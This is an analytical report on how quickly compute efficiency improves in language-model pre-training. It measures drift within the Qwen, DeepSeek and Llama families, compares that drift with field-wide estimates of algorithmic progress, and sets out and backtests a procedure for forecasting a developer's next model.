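Closing the weights also means that nobody outside Alibaba can run the base model, so every published score comes from the finished product, after post-training and often with long reasoning. Forecasters can therefore no longer use the Qwen series to track pre-training efficiency in its flagship models. Alibaba plans to release smaller models built on the same technology, and these could continue the record if it publishes their token counts and doesn't distil them from the flagship.

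### DeepSeek from 67B to V4.1

| Model | Published | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Nov 2023 | 67 | 2 | 8.0 × 10²³ | 71.3% | – |
| V2 | May 2024 | 21 | 8.1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.1% | 64.4% |
| V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 37 | 16.6 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 87.8% | 65.5% |
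| V4-Flash | Jun 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.7% | 68.3% |
| V4-Pro | Jun 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | – | 74.1% |

DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3 further, so its token count includes V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and about 1.8 trillion more. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model uses 8 billion active parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. In training, the model has to predict every token, which takes both halves of the network, so 16 billion is the right number. Using 8 billion would double the apparent drift.

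| Models compared | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 67B → V2 (on MMLU) | 2.8× (2.0–6.7) | 11× (4.7–79) |
| V2 → V3 | 1.7× (1.1–5.5) | 2.3× (1.1–14) |
| V3 → V3.2 | 1.0× (1.0–1.1) | 1.0× (1.0–1.2) |
| V3.2 → V4-Flash | 2.2× (2.0–2.9) | 4.8× (3.8–8.2) |
| V4-Flash → V4.1-Flash | 1.4× (1.1–2.5) | 3.6× (1.3–39) |
| V4-Pro → V4.1-Flash | 2.5× (2.4–2.6) | 37× (33–48) |

Apart from the V3.2 update, the first pair is the best matched, with compute within about 30%. The step from V2 to V3 is less certain because compute tripled. The V3.2 row is nearly flat, as expected for a model that DeepSeek retrained mainly to handle long texts more efficiently. Alibaba's tests put that step at 1.3×, though the two scores come from different rounds of testing.

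The yearly rates are again unreliable. V4's report came six months after V3.2's, which gives 4.8× per year, but V3.2 was an update to an older recipe. The gain from V3, which came eighteen months before V4, is 2.3×, or 1.7× per year. The V4 and V4.1 reports are only three months apart, so the last two yearly figures mean very little.

DeepSeek says it made V4-Flash more efficient than V3.2 by improving architecture, data and training together. The efficiency multiplier varies widely between two coding tests reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from 3.5× on HumanEval to 0.6× on BigCodeBench. Some of this gap may be noise, because HumanEval has only 164 problems, but a gap this wide probably also reflects what each model's training set happened to contain.

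V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a recipe, and V4.1-Flash falls between them in compute. A line through those two models therefore gives the compute that the V4 recipe would need to match each of V4.1-Flash's scores, without a borrowed slope.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 73.5% | 74.1% | 2.7× |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 46.5% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 1.9× |
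| MATH | 57.4% | 64.5% | 61.1% | 1.2× |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 30.1% | 55.2% | 42.3% | 1.1× |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 86.9% | 87.5% | 86.1% | Below 0.6× |

This also resolves the conflict between 1.4× and 2.5× in the previous table. V4's slope on MMLU-Pro is only 0.45 logits per tenfold increase in compute, and both comparisons give 2.7× at that slope. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard are too close to the ceiling to separate the three models.

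Scores on facts follow total parameters more than training compute. V4-Flash, V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro have 284 billion, 552 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and their scores rise in that order. Interpolating by total size alone predicts 39.7% for V4.1-Flash, a little below its actual 42.3%, and the model's extra 196 billion parameters of lookup memory could account for the difference.

DeepSeek also tested the three models on text it had held out of training, including internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1-Flash predicted all of it better than V4-Pro with less than half the compute, which implies a compute efficiency gain of at least 2.2×. This is good evidence that the MMLU-Pro gain doesn't come only from practice on similar questions. But DeepSeek collected the text from its recent daily work and had just added newer code to its training data, so some of V4.1-Flash's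 advantage may come from its data being more recent.

### What DeepSeek credits

DeepSeek's reports have usually emphasized model design, whereas Alibaba's emphasize data. V2 introduced most of the changes behind the first jump. It split each expert into smaller ones, so that the router could choose a more precise combination for each token, and kept a few shared experts always active for common knowledge. It also compressed what the attention mechanism stores about earlier text, which cut the memory needed for this by 93%. V3 kept this design and added a gentler way of balancing work between experts, a training objective of predicting more than one token ahead, and 8-bit arithmetic.

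V4 compresses attention further, strengthens the connections between layers and uses Muon, a training algorithm that DeepSeek credits with faster convergence. DeepSeek also included more long documents in the training data and filtered out auto-generated pages more strictly.

With V4.1, DeepSeek shifted its emphasis towards data, and it attributes the stronger base model largely to better curation. It removed low-quality machine translation and text written by weaker models, reasoning that such text mostly repeats existing information and may do harm over a long training run. Alibaba, by contrast, had used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of training data. Both developers' recipes improved, so neither choice is obviously the right one.

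### Savings that aren't drift

Several improvements that developers advertise save chip time or money without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek's early models show how much savings in chip time can differ from savings in operations, because DeepSeek published the chip-hours each model took per trillion tokens.

| Model | FLOP per token | H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
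| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 402 billion | 300,600 |
| V2 | 126 billion | 172,800 |
| V3 | 222 billion | 180,000 |

DeepSeek-V2 needed 3.2 times fewer operations per token than DeepSeek's 67B model, but chip-hours per token fell by only 42.5%, because mixture-of-experts models like V2 are harder to run efficiently. DeepSeek recovered the lost efficiency with V3, which needed 1.8 times as many operations per token as V2 but only 4% more chip-hours. Much of the improvement came from 8-bit arithmetic and better coordination between chips.

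Measured in chip-hours, the drift is 1.5× from DeepSeek 67B to V2 and 2.9× from V2 to V3. Measured in FLOP, the first drift is larger, at 2.8× against 1.7× for the second. The chip-hour figures matter for DeepSeek's budget, but they would mislead a forecaster who starts from a declared FLOP total.

Alibaba has reported similar savings. The Decoder reports that better parallelisation made training Qwen3-Max 30% more efficient than training its predecessor, and Alibaba says 8-bit arithmetic sped up Qwen3.5 by more than 10%. Both changes saved chip time. A training method can also lengthen training without adding much capability. One of DeepSeek's fixes for instability in V4 slowed training by about 20% while it was switched on.

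V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations to generate a token at the end of a million-token text, and Qwen4-Max cut the average cost of a task on one of Alibaba's internal tests from $4.43 to $1.67. These are savings in using the models, and they don't measure how much training compute the capability took. Compressed attention also saves some operations in training, but the 6ND rule leaves out attention for every model, so the drift doesn't include that saving.

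### Distillation from US models

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but didn't publish it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, many of them aimed at reasoning.

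DeepSeek answered the earlier charge in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its reasoning model. It said that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many such answers, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

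Outsiders can't settle this from the weights. But if each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.005% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Flash. That is far too little to explain a 2× gain in a base model. It could matter much more in post-training, where a small number of good examples has a large effect, which is one more reason to use base models to measure drift.

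Text from stronger models that has spread across the web is harder to dismiss as a cause. Every developer who crawls the web collects it, and a 2026 crawl contains much more of it than a 2023 crawl. Some of the drift in both families may therefore come from compute that other companies used.

Alibaba openly describes its use of distillation in Qwen, which is mostly from other Qwen models. Older Qwen models generated part of Qwen3's pre-training text, and Alibaba distilled larger Qwen3 models into smaller ones during post-training. Alibaba found that this post-training distillation took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning. The base scores above are from before post-training.

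### Mathematics benchmarks

Qwen's math results have been challenged more directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used subset of the MATH benchmark, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5's release, its rate was zero. This difference is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the training data.

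Alibaba's reports describe a filter that removes a training text if it shares a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test question and the overlap covers at least 60% of the shorter of the two. Such a filter can miss a rewritten problem, or one inside a longer page that has been reformatted. The experiment tested a specialised mathematics model, not the general Qwen2.5. But Alibaba also trained Qwen2.5 on that model's data, so the general models were probably exposed too.

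The finding is weaker evidence about frontier models as a group. Zhang and colleagues found no clear contamination on the 2025 AIME, and models may improve quickly at mathematics for legitimate reasons. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 11 times as effective on MATH Level 5, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro.

The simplest precaution is to compare the results with and without the mathematics tests. The next table averages the gains in logits over several tests, then converts the average at the middle slope. For Qwen, the tests are MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and MATH. For DeepSeek, TriviaQA and HumanEval replace MMLU-Pro. The last column leaves out GSM8K and MATH.

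| Step | All tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 72B → Qwen2 72B | 3.0× | 2.5× (1.5–8.5) |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4× | 0.9× (0.9–1.0) |
| Qwen2.5 72B → Qwen3 235B-A22B | 4.6× | 3.8× (3.0–6.8) |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B → Qwen3.5, if 36 trillion tokens | 2.9× | 3.0× (2.4–5.5) |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B → V2 | 3.7× | 1.9× (1.5–3.4) |
| V2 → V3 | 1.9× | 1.8× (1.1–5.9) |
| V3.2 → V4-Flash | 1.6× | 1.8× (1.7–2.1) |

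For Qwen, mathematics tests matter most in the step to Qwen2.5, when Alibaba added its specialised data. Without them, the apparent gain of 1.4× disappears. They hardly matter in the step to Qwen3, where Alibaba reported fifteen tests and the multiplier is 4.3× with or without the three mathematics tests. Coding improved most in that step.

DeepSeek has the largest change in the table. Between the 67B model and V2, its MATH score rose from 18.7% to 43.6%, which on its own would be a multiplier of 27×. A developer can make a gain that large only once, when it has barely trained on mathematics before. Leaving out the MATH score halves the drift for this step and makes DeepSeek's record look even, at 1.9×, 1.8× and 1.8×.

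That evenness is partly luck, since with only MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard the same three steps are 3.2×, 2.1× and 1.5×, a steady decline. The steps also took five, eight and about six months, with a year of updates to V3 in between, so equal gains per generation don't mean equal gains per year.

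## Comparing a family's shift with the field-wide rate of progress

Few developers have more than two or three generations with measurable drift, so an outsider may prefer to use the field-wide rate, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year across all developers. Published estimates range from under 2× to about 60× per year. Much of that spread exists because the estimates measure different things, and only some of them are comparable with a single family's drift.

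### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to fix a level of capability and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how quickly the compute needed falls. If the first model to reach some score used 10²⁵ FLOP and the model that reached it with the least compute a year later used 10²⁴, the rate is 10× per year.

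This method requires few assumptions, but few models set efficiency records at any one capability level, and two records set close together in time can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. As Ho and colleagues point out, a line through those two models implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

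The other method fits a statistical model of compute, capability and time to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced a model's N parameters and D tokens with effective amounts that grow with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

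D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) each year. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to about 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×), which later work usually rounds to 3×.

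The effects of compute and time are hard to separate statistically. In 2025, Ho and colleagues got very different rates from the same set of capability scores, depending on the method. Their main estimate, 6×, uses the slope from the Llama generations. Using the slope from all models with known compute gave 2.7× (95% interval 1.1–6.5), because that fit leaves out release date and so attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20× (7–40), but the two rose together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Fitting lines through record-setting models gave a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. Including distilled models had a much smaller effect, changing the main estimate only to 5×.

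### Estimates since 2025

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon at a 50% success rate and estimated progress at about 3.5× per year. They also found that one slope fitted both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 well. When they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own level, the shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% once they corrected for over-training. This is some support for using one family's slope for another, though two families are a small sample and many of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores.

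*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measbures the cost of running models rather than training them. It multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token and estimates how fast that cost fell at a given score. Among the models that set records for price or accuracy, the cost fell by about 5× to 10× per year on most tests. To isolate technical progress, the paper keeps only open-weight models, which carry little mark-up because many companies can host them, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. The cost decline that remains is about 3× per year.

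*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* found its 3× in training compute at a fixed loss, whereas the price study found its 3× in running costs at a fixed benchmark score, so the two figures don't confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that running costs have fallen mostly because small models are distilled from ever-better teacher models, which would make the match a coincidence.

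Two newer estimates are lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition with documented records to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Training recipes became about 30 times as efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026, or 1.6× per year, and adding a rough estimate for better data raises this to 2.2×. Nearly all the time saved during the competition came from doing fewer operations, which supports measuring efficiency in FLOP. Faster code and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1×. However, some of the tricks work only on small models, and the size limit excludes gains that appear only at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that no single multiplier accurately describes progress that favours large training runs.

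*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× per year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Two of the estimates come from the price study and the 2012–2023 study, so the pooled rate isn't independent of them. The other two are 2.5× from image recognition and only 1.1× for language-model improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale.

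At the high end, Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. This is a judgement, and Ho warns that it could change from one day to the next. The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

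| Estimate | What it measures | Method | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× (95%: 1.5–64 with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed score on a stitched scale | Statistical model with Llama's slopes | 6× (1–50 across the Llama slopes) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | Statistical model | 3–3.5× (95%: 2–40) |
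| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of running open models at a fixed score, after hardware | Regression on record-setters | 3× (90%: about 1.5–8) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Training compute to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | Lines through record-setters | Median 16×, overall guess 20× (80%: 2–200) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | Judgement | 10× (80%: 2–50) |
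| Gundlach, 2026 | Compute to train a small model to a fixed loss | Competition records | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Several kinds of efficiency | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× (1.5–7.5) |

The disagreement over the field-wide rate of progress carries over into policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2× to 6× per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites 3× to 60×.

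### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Scher's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve from better recipes when compute is held fixed.

Catch-up is easier to measure because it needs only the compute, score and release date of models that exist. Frontier progress depends on how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the best new model. Nobody has run that comparison, so researchers usually estimate the amount by extending the old recipe's curve.

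Catch-up may well be faster than frontier progress, because later developers can distil the model they are trying to match or have it write training data, and they already know the goal is achievable. But frontier progress could also be faster. If the old recipe's curve flattens at high compute, it might need an enormous training run to match a new frontier model, which would make the frontier multiplier very large.

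Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve levels on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The median rate of efficiency improvement was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 57×, rounded to "60×" in the title.

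One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher recalculated without these two models, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×. The critic accepted that they didn't explain the result.

The critic's other main complaint, that the results vary too widely to trust, is harder to dismiss. The twelve levels gave rates from 2.1× to about 30,000× per year. The highest rate comes from a level where Grok 3 set the first record and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with far less compute. Without that level, the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×. Scher answered that he doesn't rely on the exact number, and that almost every level is well above the 3× he had previously believed. Eleven of the twelve are above 5×, so his answer is a fair defence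 of the median, but it doesn't justify the 60× figure.

Errors in the compute estimates also inflate the rates this method gives. It selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so a model with underestimated compute is especially likely to set a record. An early version of the analysis gave rates around 200× because of a few such mistakes in the database.

Scher also conceded that developers have tuned newer models more heavily for benchmarks. Scher and the critic disagreed about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These models therefore need less training compute to reach a given score, but more compute per answer. Scher regards this as progress like any other and thinks the cost of an answer is usually too small to matter. The critic replied that it matters for economically useful tasks at the edge of what models can do.

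Reasoning can make efficiency gains harder to measure, as two Qwen models show. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, beat Qwen2.5 72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens to answer the same questions. The base versions of the two models, which do no such reasoning, also scored similarly to each other, so most of the 11× gain seems to be real. It falls within the 4.4–16× range found earlier for the larger Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model and, like that figure, includes the one-off gain from changing architecture.

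The critic and Scher ended up fairly close, agreeing that 3× is too low for catch-up. At the level DeepSeek had just reached, the critic forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year, while Scher forecast 20×.

The distinction also affects how to treat distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate in 2025, which Scher considers unprincipled because later developers can learn from earlier models. Each choice makes sense for a different question. A forecast of how soon a small developer will match today's best model should count distillation, but a forecast of the leading developer's next model shouldn't, since that developer has no stronger teacher. Alibaba and Meta have been between these two cases, usually behind the best closed models but training their own largest models as teachers.

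Judging by running costs, catch-up appears to be fastest just behind the frontier. In the price study, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31× per year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may have relied more on distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

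*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that treating all developers as equally efficient, as the 2012–2023 study does, can distort the estimated rate of progress even with perfect data. Developers choose their compute and data partly according to how good their recipes are, and the regression doesn't account for recipe quality.

Suppose developers with better recipes also use more data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates the return to data and underestimates how much of the improvement over the years came from better recipes, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with better recipes use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without more, the estimated rate is too high.

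Whitfill proves this for a simplified case in which only the amount of data limits the model. In a large sample,

estimated rate − true rate = −(g + d) × s / (v + s)

g is the true yearly growth rate of data efficiency, and d is the yearly growth rate of dataset size. The covariance s is positive if better developers use more data and negative if they use less. The variance v is how much log dataset size varies between models after accounting for date. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown, more data helps, recipes have improved, and v + s isn't negative. Then the error has the opposite sign to s. Its size grows with d, so this way of measuring progress is less accurate when datasets are growing quickly.

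Whitfill tested how large the error could be by simulating results with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2012–2023 study and a true rate of 45% per year. The regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2012–2023 study's estimate of the rate of progress may be too high. Its value for β, the exponent in the Chinchilla formula that measures the return to data, is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the recipe fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is a ratio with β in the denominator, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high. Because the growth is exponential, dividing its rate by nine would turn 3× per year into the ninth root of 3, or only 1.13×.

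Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The speedrun is a partial check, because competitors there train to the same loss under the same rules, so this kind of selection can't arise. Its rate of 1.6× per year is well above 1.13×, even without better data. The full ninefold correction therefore looks too large, although a smaller one could easily be right.

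A matched pair from one developer mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't compare developers of different quality. The bias can still enter if the slope is taken from another analysis. The standard slopes come from a regression by Mertens and colleagues that gives each developer its own level, which removes the part of hidden quality that stays constant over time but not the part that changes.

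### From a yearly rate to a generation

Generations arrive at irregular intervals, so a yearly rate has to be converted before it can be compared with a measured shift:

expected shift = rate^(years between releases)

Over 18 months, annual efficiency gains of 3×, 6× and 10× compound to 5.2×, 14.7× and 32×. Ho's 80% range of 2× to 50× per year becomes 2.8× to 354×. With compute unchanged and the middle slope of 0.789, a developer whose last model scored 50% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing would reach 64% at 3× per year, 72% at 6× and 77% at 10×.

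The next table compares the family shifts from the last two sections with the shifts each rate predicts. All the measured shifts use the middle slope and actual compute. Mistral is absent because it hasn't disclosed enough token counts.

| Models compared | Months apart | Measured shift | At 3× per year | At 6× per year | At 10× per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 8B | 9 | 0.7× | 2.3× | 3.8× | 5.6× |
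| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 9.2× | 2.1× | 3.3× | 4.6× |
| Qwen1.5 72B → Qwen2 72B | 4 | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2.5 32B | 3 | 0.8× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5 72B → Qwen3 32B | 7 | 3.0× | 1.9× | 2.8× | 3.8× |
| Qwen2.5 72B → Qwen3 235B-A22B | 7 | 6.4× | 1.9× | 2.8× | 3.8× |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B → V2 | 5 | 2.8× | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.6× |
| DeepSeek V2 → V3 | 8 | 1.7× | 2.1× | 3.3× | 4.6× |
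| DeepSeek V3 → V4-Flash | 18 | 2.3× | 5.2× | 14.7× | 32× |

Of the nine shifts, only the three from a dense model to a mixture of experts exceeded 10× per year. Of the other six, only Qwen3 32B's kept up with 6× per year, and four were below 3×. A forecaster who applied 10× per year to DeepSeek after V3 would have expected V4-Flash to be 32 times as efficient as V3, but the measured gain was 2.3× (1.9–3.3× across the three slopes).

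These comparisons are noisy over short gaps, so longer spans are more useful. From V2 in May 2024 to V4.1-Flash in September 2026, DeepSeek's compute efficiency on MMLU-Pro rose 5.3×, or 2.0× per year. Qwen's also rose 5.3×, but in the 15 months from Qwen1.5 72B to Qwen3 235B-A22B, or 3.8× per year. For Llama, multiplying the steps from Llama 2 70B to Maverick gives about 6× in 21 months, or 2.9× per year.

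These rates are rough. Across the three standard slopes, the total gain ranges from 2.2× to 45× for DeepSeek and from 2.3× to 41× for Qwen. Llama's figure combines two tests, and counting the compute used to run Maverick's teacher, Behemoth, would cancel almost all of the gain. Still, all three central estimates are between 2× and 4× per year, close to the older field-wide figure and well below 10×. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5× total gain from shared progress, which is in the same range when converted to an annual rate. It is about 2.2× per year over the study's full two and a half years, or 3.5× per year between the midpoints of its first and last periods.

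The family shifts are smaller than Ho's 10× partly because they come from base models, while his estimate includes post-training. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on tests such as GPQA and MATH, and a comparison of base models doesn't capture that gain. An outsider forecasting a finished reasoning model therefore can't simply use 2× to 4×.

Over-training also affects the comparison, but how depends on the estimate. Scher's analysis and the main 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues use actual compute, so a trend towards over-training lowers them as well as the measured family shifts. The 2012–2023 study treats model size and data separately, so its estimate is better compared with the family shifts corrected for over-training. The correction raises Llama 3 8B's shift from 0.7× to 3.9×, above the 2.3× expected at a rate of 3× per year.

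### Why the best models outpace each family

The remaining gap has to do with which models define the field-wide rate. Most estimates follow the best model at each date, whoever made it, and a line through those models can rise faster and more smoothly than a line through any one family's models.

Suppose three developers each become three times as efficient per year on average. Each releases a new model every year, but they start at different times and from different levels of efficiency. Each number is a new model's efficiency relative to that of developer A's first model.

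| Month | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | – | – | 1× |
| 6 | – | 2.5× | – | 2.5× |
| 12 | 1× | – | 5× | 5× |
| 18 | – | 7.5× | – | 7.5× |
| 24 | 9× | – | 15× | 15× |

The best model improves in every half-year and gains 15× over two years, or 3.9× per year. No single developer improved that fast. Developer A made no progress in the first year and then jumped 9×, but the last column doesn't show this because B and C released better models in the meantime. Someone forecasting A's second model from the field-wide rate would have predicted a 3.9× gain, when in fact there was none.

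The line rises faster because developer C entered the data late. If C had been improving at the same pace before its first release, it would already have been at 1.7× in month 0. Including that unreleased model would raise the line's starting point and reduce the two-year gain to 9×, or 3× per year, the same rate as each developer's. If the developer with the best model at the end was in the data from the start, the best-model line can't have risen faster over the whole period than that developer did. DeepSeek and Alibaba entered the record after Meta, so a line that passes from Llama to their models includes differences in level between developers as well as drift.

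Scatter in efficiency between models adds to the effect when the number of models grows. With the 41-fold gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile models found earlier, the best of 40 models will typically be about 2.5 times as efficient as the best of ten, even if no developer's recipe has improved. Open developers have released many more models each year since 2023, so some of the apparent progress among the most efficient models may just come from having more models to choose from.

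The price study shows that progress can be much faster among the best models than across all models. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found progress of 3.2× per year among the record-setters after allowing for hardware. When they included every open-weight model, the estimate was 0.85×, with a 90% interval of 0.4× to 1.7×, which means no detectable progress. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the rate fell from 3.3× to 1.9×. They suspect that the developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed or other skills. The same may be true of a developer whose next model an outsider is trying to predict.

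## Predicting a developer's next generation and checking the error

A forecast for the next generation starts from the developer's latest curve and adds a guess at how far the new recipe will shift it. The guess can come from the developer's own record or from the field-wide rate. Both are noisy, so the forecast needs a range as well as a central estimate.

### The procedure

1. Read off the score that the latest curve predicts at the new model's compute, and convert it to a logit. If the declared compute includes post-training, subtract that part first.
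2. Choose a drift M for the expected gap between releases. A yearly rate r becomes r^(months / 12).
3. Add b log₁₀ M to the logit, where b is the slope. If M comes from the developer's own models, use the slope that went into measuring it, so that an error in the slope mostly cancels.
4. Choose a factor R by which M could be wrong in either direction, and repeat step 3 with M / R and M × R.
5. Convert all three logits back into scores.

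Suppose a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP, and its old curve predicts 50% on MMLU-Pro at that compute, after adjusting for guessing. If efficiency improves 3× per year, the drift over 15 months is about 4×. At a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that adds 0.48 logits and raises the forecast to 62%. If the drift could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, it lies between 1.3× and 12×, and the forecast lies between 52% and 70%.

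That range is too narrow if the factor of 3 covers only the recipe, because the new model may also be unusually good or bad for its recipe. Independent errors combine as squares:

(log R)² = (log R_drift)² + (log R_model)²

For base models with a 5-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, R_model is the square root of 5, or 2.2. Combining it with the factor of 3 gives 3.9, and the range becomes 50% to 72%. The extra widening is small because the larger error accounts for most of the combined error.

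An outsider has to guess the height of a new generation's curve only until its first model comes out. After that, they can measure the height directly, as Maia Polo and colleagues do with a generation's smallest model.

### Hiding the latest generation

The usual test of such a procedure is hindcasting, which means forecasting a known result from earlier data alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) did this for many technologies, normally using five yearly changes to fit each forecast. It assumed that cumulative production was known in advance, much as the outsider here knows the new model's compute. Language model families have far less history, with only one to three earlier generation changes per forecast.

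The test below holds out each family's latest generation with known compute. It excludes Mistral because token counts are missing, and Qwen's latest usable generation is Qwen3. Each forecast starts from one earlier model and uses a slope of 0.789. The "own average" rule converts the family's total past drift into a yearly rate. The field-wide rule uses 3× per year, a 2024 estimate that a forecaster could have applied to all three models. The scores are raw MMLU-Pro results.

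| Hidden model | Forecast from | Actual score | No drift | Own average | 3× per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | Qwen2.5 72B | 68.2% | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | V4-Flash | 74.1% | 72% | 74% | 74% |

Every forecast was too low. The average error was 11 points with no drift, 10 with the family's own average and 7 with the field-wide rate. A rate of 10× per year would have reduced the average error to 3.5 points.

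Adopting 10× on that basis would be a mistake, because two of the three hidden models came with a switch from dense models to a mixture of experts, which happened to make the latest generation a large jump in both families. Hiding earlier generations as well gives four more forecasts, this time stated as compute multipliers because Llama 3's comparison uses MMLU.

| Hidden model | Measured drift | Own average predicts | 3× per year predicts |
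|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7× | 2.2× | 2.3× |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.8× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7× | 5.2× | 2.1× |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.3× | 8.7× | 5.2× |
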